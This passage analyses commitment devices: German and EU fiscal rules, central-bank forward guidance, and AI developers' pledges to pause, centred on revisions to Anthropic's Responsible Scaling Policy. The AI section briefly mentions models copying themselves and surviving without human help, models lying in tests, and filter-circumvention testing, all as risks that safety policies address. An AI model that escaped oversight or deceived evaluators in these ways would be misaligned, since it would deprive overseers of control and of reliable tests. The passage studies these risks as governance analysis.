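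The new coalition also promised a permanent reform. It planned to appoint an expert commission and finish legislating by the end of 2025, according to a passage quoted in *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse* (Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner, 2025). It missed that deadline. In April 2026 Reuters cited a newspaper report that the commission could not agree and that no reform would come before the next election (*Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance*, 2026). In July the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, still wanted a reform (dpa-AFX, *Klingbeil hält an Schuldenbremsen-Reform fest*, 2026), but the commission was reportedly about to give him three competing proposals (n-tv, *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen*, 2026).

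Germany can now comply with one fiscal rule while breaking another. In June 2026 the Stability Council, a group of federal and state ministers that monitors public budgets, expected the country to stay within its EU spending ceiling for 2025 and 2026, according to a paper from the Bundestag (2026). In October *Klingbeils Haushaltsplanung verstößt wohl gegen Stabilitätsvorgaben* (2026) reported that the federal government's financial plan apparently breached joint federal and state standards.

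### Do the limits reduce deficits?

Governments often break these rules. Martin Larch and his co-authors compiled a compliance database for the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, and found that EU countries had kept to the rules in only a little over half of cases since 1998. Alonso and colleagues estimate that between 2009 and 2019 about 60 per cent of advanced economies worldwide were above the limits in their debt rules and about 20 per cent were above their deficit limits. The debt figure somewhat overstates how often governments break the rules, because some rules require a country to reach the limit only later.

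A rule can restrain borrowing even if governments often break it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found that the 3 per cent limit on European deficits had made very large deficits less common. It had also made surpluses less common, as though governments treated 3 per cent as a target.

It is harder to show that countries with rules borrow less because of them. In Switzerland, government debt rose from 13 per cent of GDP in 1990 to 29 per cent in 2003, when a debt brake took effect, and fell to 20 per cent by 2016. But about 85 per cent of Swiss voters had approved the brake in a referendum, and a public that dislikes debt that much would probably have elected thrifty governments anyway. As with central bank laws, the rule may be a result of prudence rather than its cause.

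The same doubt applies to Alonso and colleagues' finding that advanced economies with stronger rules exceed their deficit limits by less. It also applies to the claim in the IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) that well-designed procedures for correcting a breach can reduce the extra interest a government pays by 25 per cent. Lenders may be charging less because of the kind of government that adopts such a procedure, rather than because of the procedure itself.

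Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano avoided the problem in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (2016). Italy imposed budget limits on all its municipalities in 1999, then exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants from 2001. A town of 4,900 people is much like one of 5,100, and neither chose whether the limits applied to it. Mayors' pay also rises at 5,000 inhabitants, so the researchers measured how the difference between towns just below and just above the line changed after 2001. This removes the effect of pay as long as that effect stayed constant.

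Towns exempt from the limits moved from balanced budgets to deficits of about 2 per cent of their total budget, mostly by keeping taxes lower. The effect was larger where the mayor could run again, where more parties sat on the council and where voters were older. All three patterns fit the political explanations of overborrowing.

This is the best evidence that fiscal rules can work, but it comes from towns whose national government could cut their grants or stop them hiring. National governments have no government above them, and those in Europe have been reluctant to penalize each other. The study is therefore evidence that enforced rules reduce deficits, but much weaker evidence about rules that a parliament imposes on itself.

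Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter combined the results of 30 studies in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018). On the whole, the studies found that rules restrained deficits and debt. The evidence was weaker in studies that allowed for the possibility that prudent governments choose stricter rules, as one would expect if part of the apparent effect came from the governments' prudence.

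### Creative accounting and independent watchdogs

A government close to a numerical limit can change the reported figure instead of its policy. In 1997, the year used to decide which countries could join the euro, France Télécom paid the French government 37.5 billion francs to take over future pension obligations. The payment reduced that year's deficit by almost half a per cent of GDP, to a reported 3 per cent, but the government still had to pay the pensions later. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, Congress once moved a military payday into a different fiscal year.

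Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff looked for such methods systematically in *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (2006). If a government reports a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP but its debt grows by 5 per cent of GDP, the deficit omits an increase of 2 per cent of GDP. The gap can have an innocent cause, such as a fall in the currency when some of the debt is in dollars. But von Hagen and Wolff found that after the EU introduced its deficit limits, governments increasingly replaced reported deficits with debt increases that the deficit did not include.

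Forecasts are even easier to manipulate. Yared cites Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger's finding that euro-area governments used overoptimistic growth forecasts to appear to comply with the rules. He also describes US states that pay employees partly in future pensions, which the states' fiscal rules don't cover. Brazil's Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 over her use of state banks to pay government expenses.

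Many countries have set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that check the government's forecasts and accounts. Alonso and colleagues counted 54 at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. More than half of the countries with fiscal rules still have no council. A council usually can't stop a budget, but it can make a breach of the rules harder to hide. In Germany, the ministers on the Stability Council largely monitor themselves. The economist Niklas Potrafke told parliament in 2025 that looser rules needed stricter supervision, and discussed an independent council as one way to provide it.

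Britain showed in September 2022 how much investors can value such a check. The government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, its fiscal council. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 within a week. The missing forecast was only one cause, because investors also disliked the tax cuts themselves and forced sales by pension funds made the rise much larger. The government dropped most of the plan within a month, faster than any EU deficit procedure has worked. A 2024 law lets the Office publish its own assessment if a government announces large tax or spending changes without asking for one.

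## 1999 to 2025: promises about future interest rates

Blinder argued that a central bank that aims only for normal output has no reason to surprise anyone, so it doesn't need to bind itself. His argument holds in the models described so far, where inflation depends on what people expected before the bank acted, but it fails if the prices firms set today depend on what they expect the bank to do next year. By the late 1990s many monetary economists were using such models, in which even a bank that aims only for normal output makes promises it will later want to break.

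### A Phillips curve that looks ahead

In the New Keynesian model, firms change their prices only now and then. If a firm has a one-in-four chance of changing its price each quarter, a price lasts a year on average, so a firm setting one has to think about future costs. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, writes the resulting Phillips curve as

πₜ = κxₜ + βEₜπₜ₊₁ + uₜ

The output gap x is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and Eₜπₜ₊₁ is the inflation people now expect for the next period. The number κ measures how strongly inflation responds to the gap, and β is a discount factor close to 1. The last term, u, is a cost shock, which raises inflation at any given level of output.

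Suppose the bank wants to keep the sum of π² + λx² over all periods as small as possible. It has no wish for extra output, so there is no inflation bias. Under discretion it takes expected inflation as given and chooses

xₜ = −(κ/λ)πₜ

Under commitment it takes into account that its later policy affects inflation now, and the best plan after the first period satisfies

xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = −(κ/λ)πₜ

A central bank acting with discretion sets the level of the output gap in response to current inflation, while a committed bank sets the change in the gap. The committed bank therefore keeps output below normal for a while after an inflationary shock has passed.

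To see why this helps, let κ and λ both be 0.5 and β be 1. A shock of 3 hits in year 0 and is gone by year 1.

| Year | Inflation, discretion | Output gap, discretion | Inflation, commitment | Output gap, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Total loss, all years | 6 | | 4.5 | |

Under discretion, firms expect zero inflation in year 1. The bank lets output fall by 2 per cent in year 0, which lowers inflation by 1 point, to 2 per cent. Under commitment, firms expect prices to fall by 0.75 per cent in year 1, so they raise their own prices by less in year 0. Inflation that year is only 1.5 per cent, and the recession is milder.

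When year 1 arrives, the bank would prefer to break its promise. The shock has gone, and the bank could have zero inflation and normal output immediately. Keeping the promise adds about 1.1 to its loss and can no longer affect the prices firms set in year 0. But if firms foresee that the bank will break the promise, the promise has no effect and the loss is 6. *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models* describes this as a second inefficiency of discretion, distinct from the inflation bias. A conservative banker wouldn't solve this problem in this example, because such a banker would fight the shock harder in year 0 but would have no more reason to hold output down in year 1.

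Discretion also leaves prices permanently 2 per cent higher, while commitment returns them to where they started. In this example, the output gap and the percentage change in the price level from its starting point always add up to zero under commitment, so the bank could announce the whole plan as a rule to keep that sum at zero. Woodford recommends rules of this type because a bank can follow them without listing every possible shock in advance.

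### The timeless perspective

The best commitment treats the first period, date zero, differently from later ones. No earlier promise binds the bank then, so it exploits whatever expectations people already hold and promises never to do so again. Lars Svensson asked "What is special about date zero?", and *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* calls such a plan "strategically incoherent" because the bank has the same reason to start afresh in every later period.

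Woodford adds a practical difficulty. Central banks constantly revise their models of the economy, and nobody would want a bank to stick to a plan based on a model it no longer believed. But if a bank could make a completely new plan after each revision, it would have a motive to find some small revision every period, and its policy would then be indistinguishable from discretion.

In 1999 he proposed that a bank should instead behave as it would have wished to commit itself to behaving "at a date far in the past", a principle he called the timeless perspective. Suppose a new governor takes over in year 1 of the example and finds last year's output gap of −1.5. A governor planning afresh would ignore that gap and choose zero inflation. One who took the timeless perspective would apply the same rule as in any other year and let prices fall by 0.75 per cent. If a revision to the model changed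 nothing important, the rule would stay the same, so there would be nothing to gain from inventing revisions. Norway's central bank has used the approach to construct its published interest-rate forecasts, according to Dennis (2010), in *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*

But a policymaker who adopts the timeless perspective remains free to choose again. Dennis points out that the policy is not time-consistent in Kydland and Prescott's sense. In his numerical example, a bank looking ahead would do better to switch to discretion whenever the last output gap was larger than about 0.5 per cent, and he doubts that a bank in that position would stay with the rule. Full commitment is only 4.3 per cent better than discretion in that example, so the bank has little to lose by switching. In *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, Sauer finds that the timeless rule does worse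 when prices are rigid, households are impatient or policymakers care a lot about output.

Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, object that another available policy can be better than the timeless rule at every date. In their model, if society wants output above normal and discounts the future, a little permanent inflation raises output slightly, and everyone would prefer it to the zero inflation that the timeless rule requires. Woodford answers a similar criticism by noting that realistic discount factors are so close to 1 that the rival rules may hardly differ. That seems a fair answer about the size of the loss, but it doesn't address Dennis's objection. The timeless perspective describes how a bank should behave if it is willing to be bound by the past, but doesn't give the bank any further reason to be willing.

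### Promising a boom after a slump

The gain from commitment is much larger when interest rates reach zero. A central bank can't push them far below that, because people would hold cash instead. By 2003, Japan's overnight rate had been close to zero for most of the previous four years. That year, Eggertsson and Woodford asked in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* what a central bank in this position could still do.

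In their example, the natural rate of interest (the rate after inflation that would keep output normal) suddenly falls from 4 per cent to −2 per cent, and each quarter it has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. A central bank that aims for zero inflation and cuts its rate to zero still leaves borrowing too expensive. Output falls, so people expect prices to fall, which makes borrowing even more expensive.

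| Policy | Output gap in the slump, per cent | Inflation in the slump, per cent | Loss (zero target = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation target | −14 | −10 | 100 |
| 1 per cent target | −7 | −4 | 24 |
| 2 per cent target | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Fixed price-level target | Slightly negative | Slightly negative | 0.07 |
| Best commitment | Slightly negative | Slightly negative | 0.04 |

The 2 per cent target prevents the slump but leaves the country with permanent inflation. Under the best commitment, the bank promises to keep its rate at zero even after the natural rate has recovered. If the slump lasts 15 quarters, it keeps the rate at zero for five more. The delay causes a brief boom and some inflation. Because people expect both, they spend more and cut prices less during the slump. A fixed price-level target does nearly as well, since any fall in prices obliges the bank to create inflation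 later, and a deeper slump automatically obliges it to create more.

The bank will be tempted to break this promise as soon as the slump ends. It could then raise its rate and have stable prices and normal output, whereas keeping its word means tolerating an unnecessary boom. In Paul Krugman's phrase, the bank has to "credibly promise to be irresponsible". The usual remedy for the inflation bias, appointing a conservative banker, does not help, because people would least expect such a banker to allow extra inflation. The bank also cannot prove its sincerity during the slump, when people see only a rate of zero and another missed target. Eggertsson and Woodford therefore advise a bank to adopt the rule in normal times, when people can see the bank follow it.

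The size of the gain is somewhat doubtful. Woodford notes that it depends on how long people expect the slump to last, and later economists found that promises about distant interest rates have implausibly strong effects in this model. They called this the forward guidance puzzle, after the term central banks use for statements about their future interest rates.

### The Federal Reserve's thresholds, 2012 to 2014

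The Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in December 2008. In August 2011 it said the rate would probably stay there at least until mid-2013, and later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Investors' forecasts of short-term rates fell after the first announcement, but people could read a date either as a promise to keep rates low during the recovery or as a forecast that the recovery would be slow. Charles Evans, the president of the Chicago Fed, called guidance that carries a commitment "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast (Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* tells the story). Evans wanted the Fed to replace the dates with economic conditions.

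In December 2012 the Fed said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, provided that it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent one to two years ahead and that long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. Unemployment was then a little under 8 per cent. The promise was mild, since it allowed inflation only half a percentage point above the 2 per cent goal, and the Fed worded it as something it "currently anticipates". Economic models often assume a firmer promise. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026), for example, treats an announced path of interest rates as a credible commitment.

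Markets barely moved, because the Fed said the thresholds were consistent with its earlier date and investors already expected no increase before 2015. But investors were less confident of this than they seemed. When Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, said in May and June 2013 that the Fed might soon slow its bond purchases, they began to expect the first rate increase sooner, although the thresholds hadn't changed. The US government's ten-year borrowing costs rose from below 2 per cent in early May to almost 3 per cent in September.

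Unemployment then fell faster than the Fed had forecast, partly because people had stopped looking for work. In December 2013, with unemployment close to 7 per cent, the Fed said it would probably not raise interest rates until well after unemployment had fallen below 6.5 per cent. In March 2014 it dropped the 6.5 per cent threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. Short-term yields rose that day after Janet Yellen, the new chair, suggested that the first rate increase might come about six months after the bond purchases ended. The first increase came in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 per cent.

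### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

On 7 August 2013, soon after Mark Carney became governor, the Bank of England said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8 to 7 per cent. The promise would lapse if the Bank thought inflation was likely to be 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months, if people no longer expected inflation to stay near the Bank's target, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a serious danger it could not otherwise contain.

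The Bank did not expect unemployment to fall to 7 per cent until 2016, but investors expected it to happen sooner. Market interest rates rose in the weeks after the announcement, and by September investors were expecting the Bank to raise rates in 2015. Unemployment did fall sooner, because employers were hiring quickly while output per worker stagnated. In January 2014 official figures put it at 7.1 per cent.

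In February 2014 the Bank revised its guidance. It said that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP, that it wanted this used up before it raised its rate, and that increases would be gradual. At the time, investors expected the first increase in the spring of 2015. In June Carney warned that it could come sooner than markets thought, and a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. The Bank left its rate unchanged until August 2016, when it made a cut, and did not raise it until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 per cent.

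Both banks kept their promise not to raise rates at least until unemployment fell to a certain level, and both waited much longer. These episodes didn't test the theory's prediction that a bank will want to raise rates too early, because inflation stayed low and neither bank had to choose between its promise and its inflation target. The thresholds failed because the banks had used unemployment as a measure of the economy's general health, and it improved well before the rest of the economy did. (An AI could also reach a capability threshold long before or after the danger that the threshold is meant to signal.) Investors who had expected the Bank to raise rates when unemployment reached 7 per cent lost money, even though they had forecast unemployment better than the Bank had.

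### The promise to make up for low inflation

Inflation had mostly run below the Fed's 2 per cent goal since 2012, and by 2020 the Fed worried that people had come to expect this. In August 2020 it adopted a weaker version of the price-level rule. After inflation had run persistently below 2 per cent, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent for some time. It also said it would respond to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level, rather than to deviations in either direction, as it had said before.

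In September the Fed added a promise about interest rates, saying it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2 per cent and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. These conditions were stricter than the 2012 thresholds, because both had to be met before the Fed would raise rates. The new promise also had no equivalent of the 2012 limit, under which the commitment lapsed if forecast inflation passed 2.5 per cent. The Fed said only, in general terms, that it would adjust policy if risks emerged.

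Investors didn't expect much of an overshoot. At the end of August 2020, US bond yields implied average inflation below 2 per cent over the next ten years. Olivier Coibion and his co-authors surveyed American households around the announcement and found that few had heard of the new strategy, and that explaining it did little to change the inflation they expected.

Then inflation rose for other reasons. On the Fed's preferred measure it passed 2 per cent in March 2021 and was close to 6 per cent by the end of the year, but the Fed kept its rate near zero because it judged that employment had not yet recovered. The Fed had also promised ample warning before it slowed its bond purchases, and it wanted to finish them before raising its rate. Investors came to expect increases sooner, and the yield on two-year government bonds climbed from about 0.2 per cent in September 2021 to almost 2 per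 cent by mid-March 2022, when the Fed first raised its rate. By the end of 2022 it had raised the rate by more than 4 percentage points.

In 2023 Gauti Eggertsson, whose work with Woodford had helped to inspire such promises, and Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the Fed, argued that the new framework and the guidance had contributed to the Fed's delay in raising rates. The employment condition looks like a cause, because it was the only one still unmet in late 2021. But the Fed also thought that inflation would soon fall by itself, and the Bank of England, which had made no comparable promise to overshoot, raised rates only three months earlier. The promise probably accounts for some months of delay and a small part of the inflation. The danger in the theory is that a central bank will break its promise, but the Fed kept its promise for too long, in circumstances it hadn't foreseen. Even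 the inflation limit from 2012 would probably not have released the Fed from the promise, because that limit applied to the Fed's own forecasts, which were too low.

The 2020 promise was also one-sided. A price-level rule would have required inflation below 2 per cent after the surge, as in the cost-shock example. The Fed aimed only to bring inflation back to 2 per cent and accepted the higher price level, as a bank with discretion would.

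On 22 August 2025 the Fed removed the make-up strategy and the language about shortfalls. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said the idea of an intentional, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant. Yields fell that day, but mainly because Powell also hinted at a rate cut, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the change. Long-term inflation expectations in bond markets stayed at roughly 2.4 per cent.

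The Fed gave up little at the time by withdrawing the promise, because its rate was above 4 per cent. The loss would come in a later slump with rates at zero, when the Fed might want people to believe in a future overshoot. It would then have to persuade them during the slump, when Eggertsson and Woodford thought persuasion would be hardest, and people would remember that the last such promise lasted five years.

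## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' pledges to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026 and replaced it with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do. It has since paused or delayed work more than once, though its remaining promises do not appear to have required it to.

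### The promise of 2023

Anthropic called its plan the Responsible Scaling Policy and built it on AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need level 3 safeguards. These included stronger filters against misuse and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief would need to run the model.

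Anthropic wrote that this scheme committed it to pause training, delay releases or both whenever it could build larger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. The pause would end when the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Anthropic could loosen these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. This exception resembles the wartime clause of the gold standard, because outsiders would probably notice such an emergency and Anthropic could not easily cause one. But Anthropic's board could also change the policy for any reason after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members.

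Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. It promised to define level 4 before training any model that needed level 3. The commitment was therefore more specific about the models of the next year or two than about the most dangerous ones.

### Two years of revisions

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

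This exit was much easier to use than the emergency clause, because in a close race some rival will probably pass a threshold eventually, and Anthropic itself would judge whether that rival's safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic loosened some of its other requirements. Under the 2023 policy, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have needed stricter safeguards. From October 2024, that ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. The company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so its staff would not have to rush. In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below.

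On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model's weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said that the biological danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take the explanation on trust when it relaxed the standard a week before having to meet it.

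The policy also achieved some of what Anthropic wanted. The company wasn't sure that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for level 3, but applied the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. In a post explaining the third version, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous content. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but other developers did adopt similar filters. Anthropic had its safeguards ready in time, so it never had to decide whether to pause.

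### Version 3.0

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. The US government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

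Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that later models would need. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also argues more generally that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before it was forced to choose between pausing and continuing.

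Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, described in an appendix about competitors.

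| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
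| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within months of a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. The promise in the first row doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead. The promise in the second row doesn't apply because one rival has weak safeguards, however careful the other is. The promise in the third row never requires a delay. Anthropic is therefore free to continue, even though this may well be the most dangerous situation.

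A pause under the promise in the first row would also use up the lead it depends on. If the nearest rival is four months behind, Anthropic would have to wait about four months at most, even if it still had no strong argument that its model was safe.

Readers of version 3.0 noticed that it was unclear about pauses in other circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix did not cover. Anthropic describes this on its policy page as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. The new sentence indicates the company's intentions but does not oblige it to do anything.

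### A threshold that is hard to define

The promises about delay depend on what counts as a highly capable model. In February 2026 Anthropic defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. It revised the related threshold for automated research in April and again in July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic now considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

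If a normal year's improvements in computing and methods are worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate of progress is worth an 81-fold increase, because the gains compound. Anthropic conceded in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus dated 10 November 2026. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It acknowledged in the same prospectus that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

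METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. An outsider trying to hold Anthropic to a promise based on this threshold would have found it very hard to prove a breach.

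Under the policy as it stood in 2025, if a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic would have had to hold back until its security was strong enough to stop hackers working for foreign states. Under version 3.4, it plans ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and external review of its reports. Reaching the threshold may also satisfy half of the condition in the first row of the table, but Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that same month that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

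Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of goals, gives more specific dates than the policy does. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic had also postponed the deadline for one set of security projects from May to September. While it considered which goals would help most, it retired its goal of checking that Claude's training matched the company's published principles.

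None of these goals is a promise to pause. The closest is a plan to publish, by 15 January 2027, proposals for how governments could control the pace of AI development. Anthropic can also meet that goal by explaining why it decided not to publish them.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version by arguing that rigid promises had distorted the company's assessment of risk. This is easy to believe, because if finding that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, the assessors have a strong reason to hope it hasn't, and ambiguous tests leave them room to conclude that.

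Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company in that position can avoid pausing and still keep its promise by resolving each doubt in its own favour. In November, when meeting a similar threshold would not trigger an automatic pause, Anthropic announced that it had met one.

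But the two decisions are hard to compare, because models had improved in the meantime and a company that sells shares can be sued if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus. According to Zinner, METR also thought that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress had accelerated, which suggests that dropping the pause did not remove every reason to play down a finding.

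Karnofsky also argued that a pause by one company doesn't help, because if rivals continue at full speed, the world reaches dangerous AI at nearly the same date and a careful developer is no longer at the front. This seems right about a long pause by a company with close competitors. It is less convincing about a short one, which might give the company time to fix a specific weakness in its security and might encourage others to do the same. Amodei believes that other companies copy responsible practices when these attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks that people underestimate it.

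Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Breaking it therefore does harm even if the new policy is better. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise, or who defended the company to sceptical colleagues, cannot undo that.

Amodei gives some evidence that such people exist, though he was making a different point. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He doesn't say how many had the promise to pause in mind. But a company that uses its practices to recruit people owes them an explanation when it abandons one.

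The objection suggests that people will discount Anthropic's next promises, including those in the appendix about competitors, though it doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept the old one for ever. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the company can change the new policy at any time, and concludes that "the central principle is trust". He expects the policy to influence what Anthropic does but sees little in its plans that would bind the company in any important way. He thinks the risk reports and the roadmap matter most, and with these outsiders can at least see whether Anthropic has published what it said it would.

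Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were more favourable. They argued that it is better for a company to say honestly what it will do than to make a promise it would not keep. A false promise may persuade governments and the public that they needn't act, when an honest statement would let them plan for the real situation.

Their argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to break the promise, and nobody knows, because the company never had to choose. If there was even a modest chance that it would have paused, it gave up that chance when it withdrew the promise. Anthropic also said that the prospect of having to hold back a model had made its staff build safeguards sooner, so the promise had an effect even without a pause. Being candid afterwards also doesn't help those who had relied on the promise. Still, if Anthropic's leaders had privately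 decided by early 2026 that they would not pause alone, saying so was better than leaving the promise in place.

### What other developers have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the highest level of danger, "critical", until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model at the level below, "high", must have safeguards before release.

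OpenAI may relax these requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 provision had no equivalent of that last condition, so OpenAI's clause was stricter. If both companies followed OpenAI's rule, neither could use the other's low standards as a reason to adopt lower ones.

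Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, committed the company to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company described its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's, because Google DeepMind did not have to show that a particular rival had done anything dangerous.

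Meta's framework of February 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it can't reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" acts partly as a competitor clause. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same catastrophe, the commitment may never apply to Meta's model, however dangerous it is.

xAI committed itself to less. Its framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits on how often its models may answer dangerous requests or lie in tests, and it provides that the company may temporarily shut down a system whose continued operation would unjustifiably raise the risk of a catastrophe. The word "may" leaves that decision entirely to xAI.

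Two organisations that campaign for stricter safety have scored these companies. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated each company's risk management, and the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade a wider range of safety practices.

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
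| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |

SaferAI's researchers later calculated that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 52 per cent. Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, so they don't reflect that change. SaferAI did lower Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 revision, because the new thresholds and safeguards were less specific. These scores mainly measure what companies have published and put in place, and a company with an excellent document might still refuse to pause.

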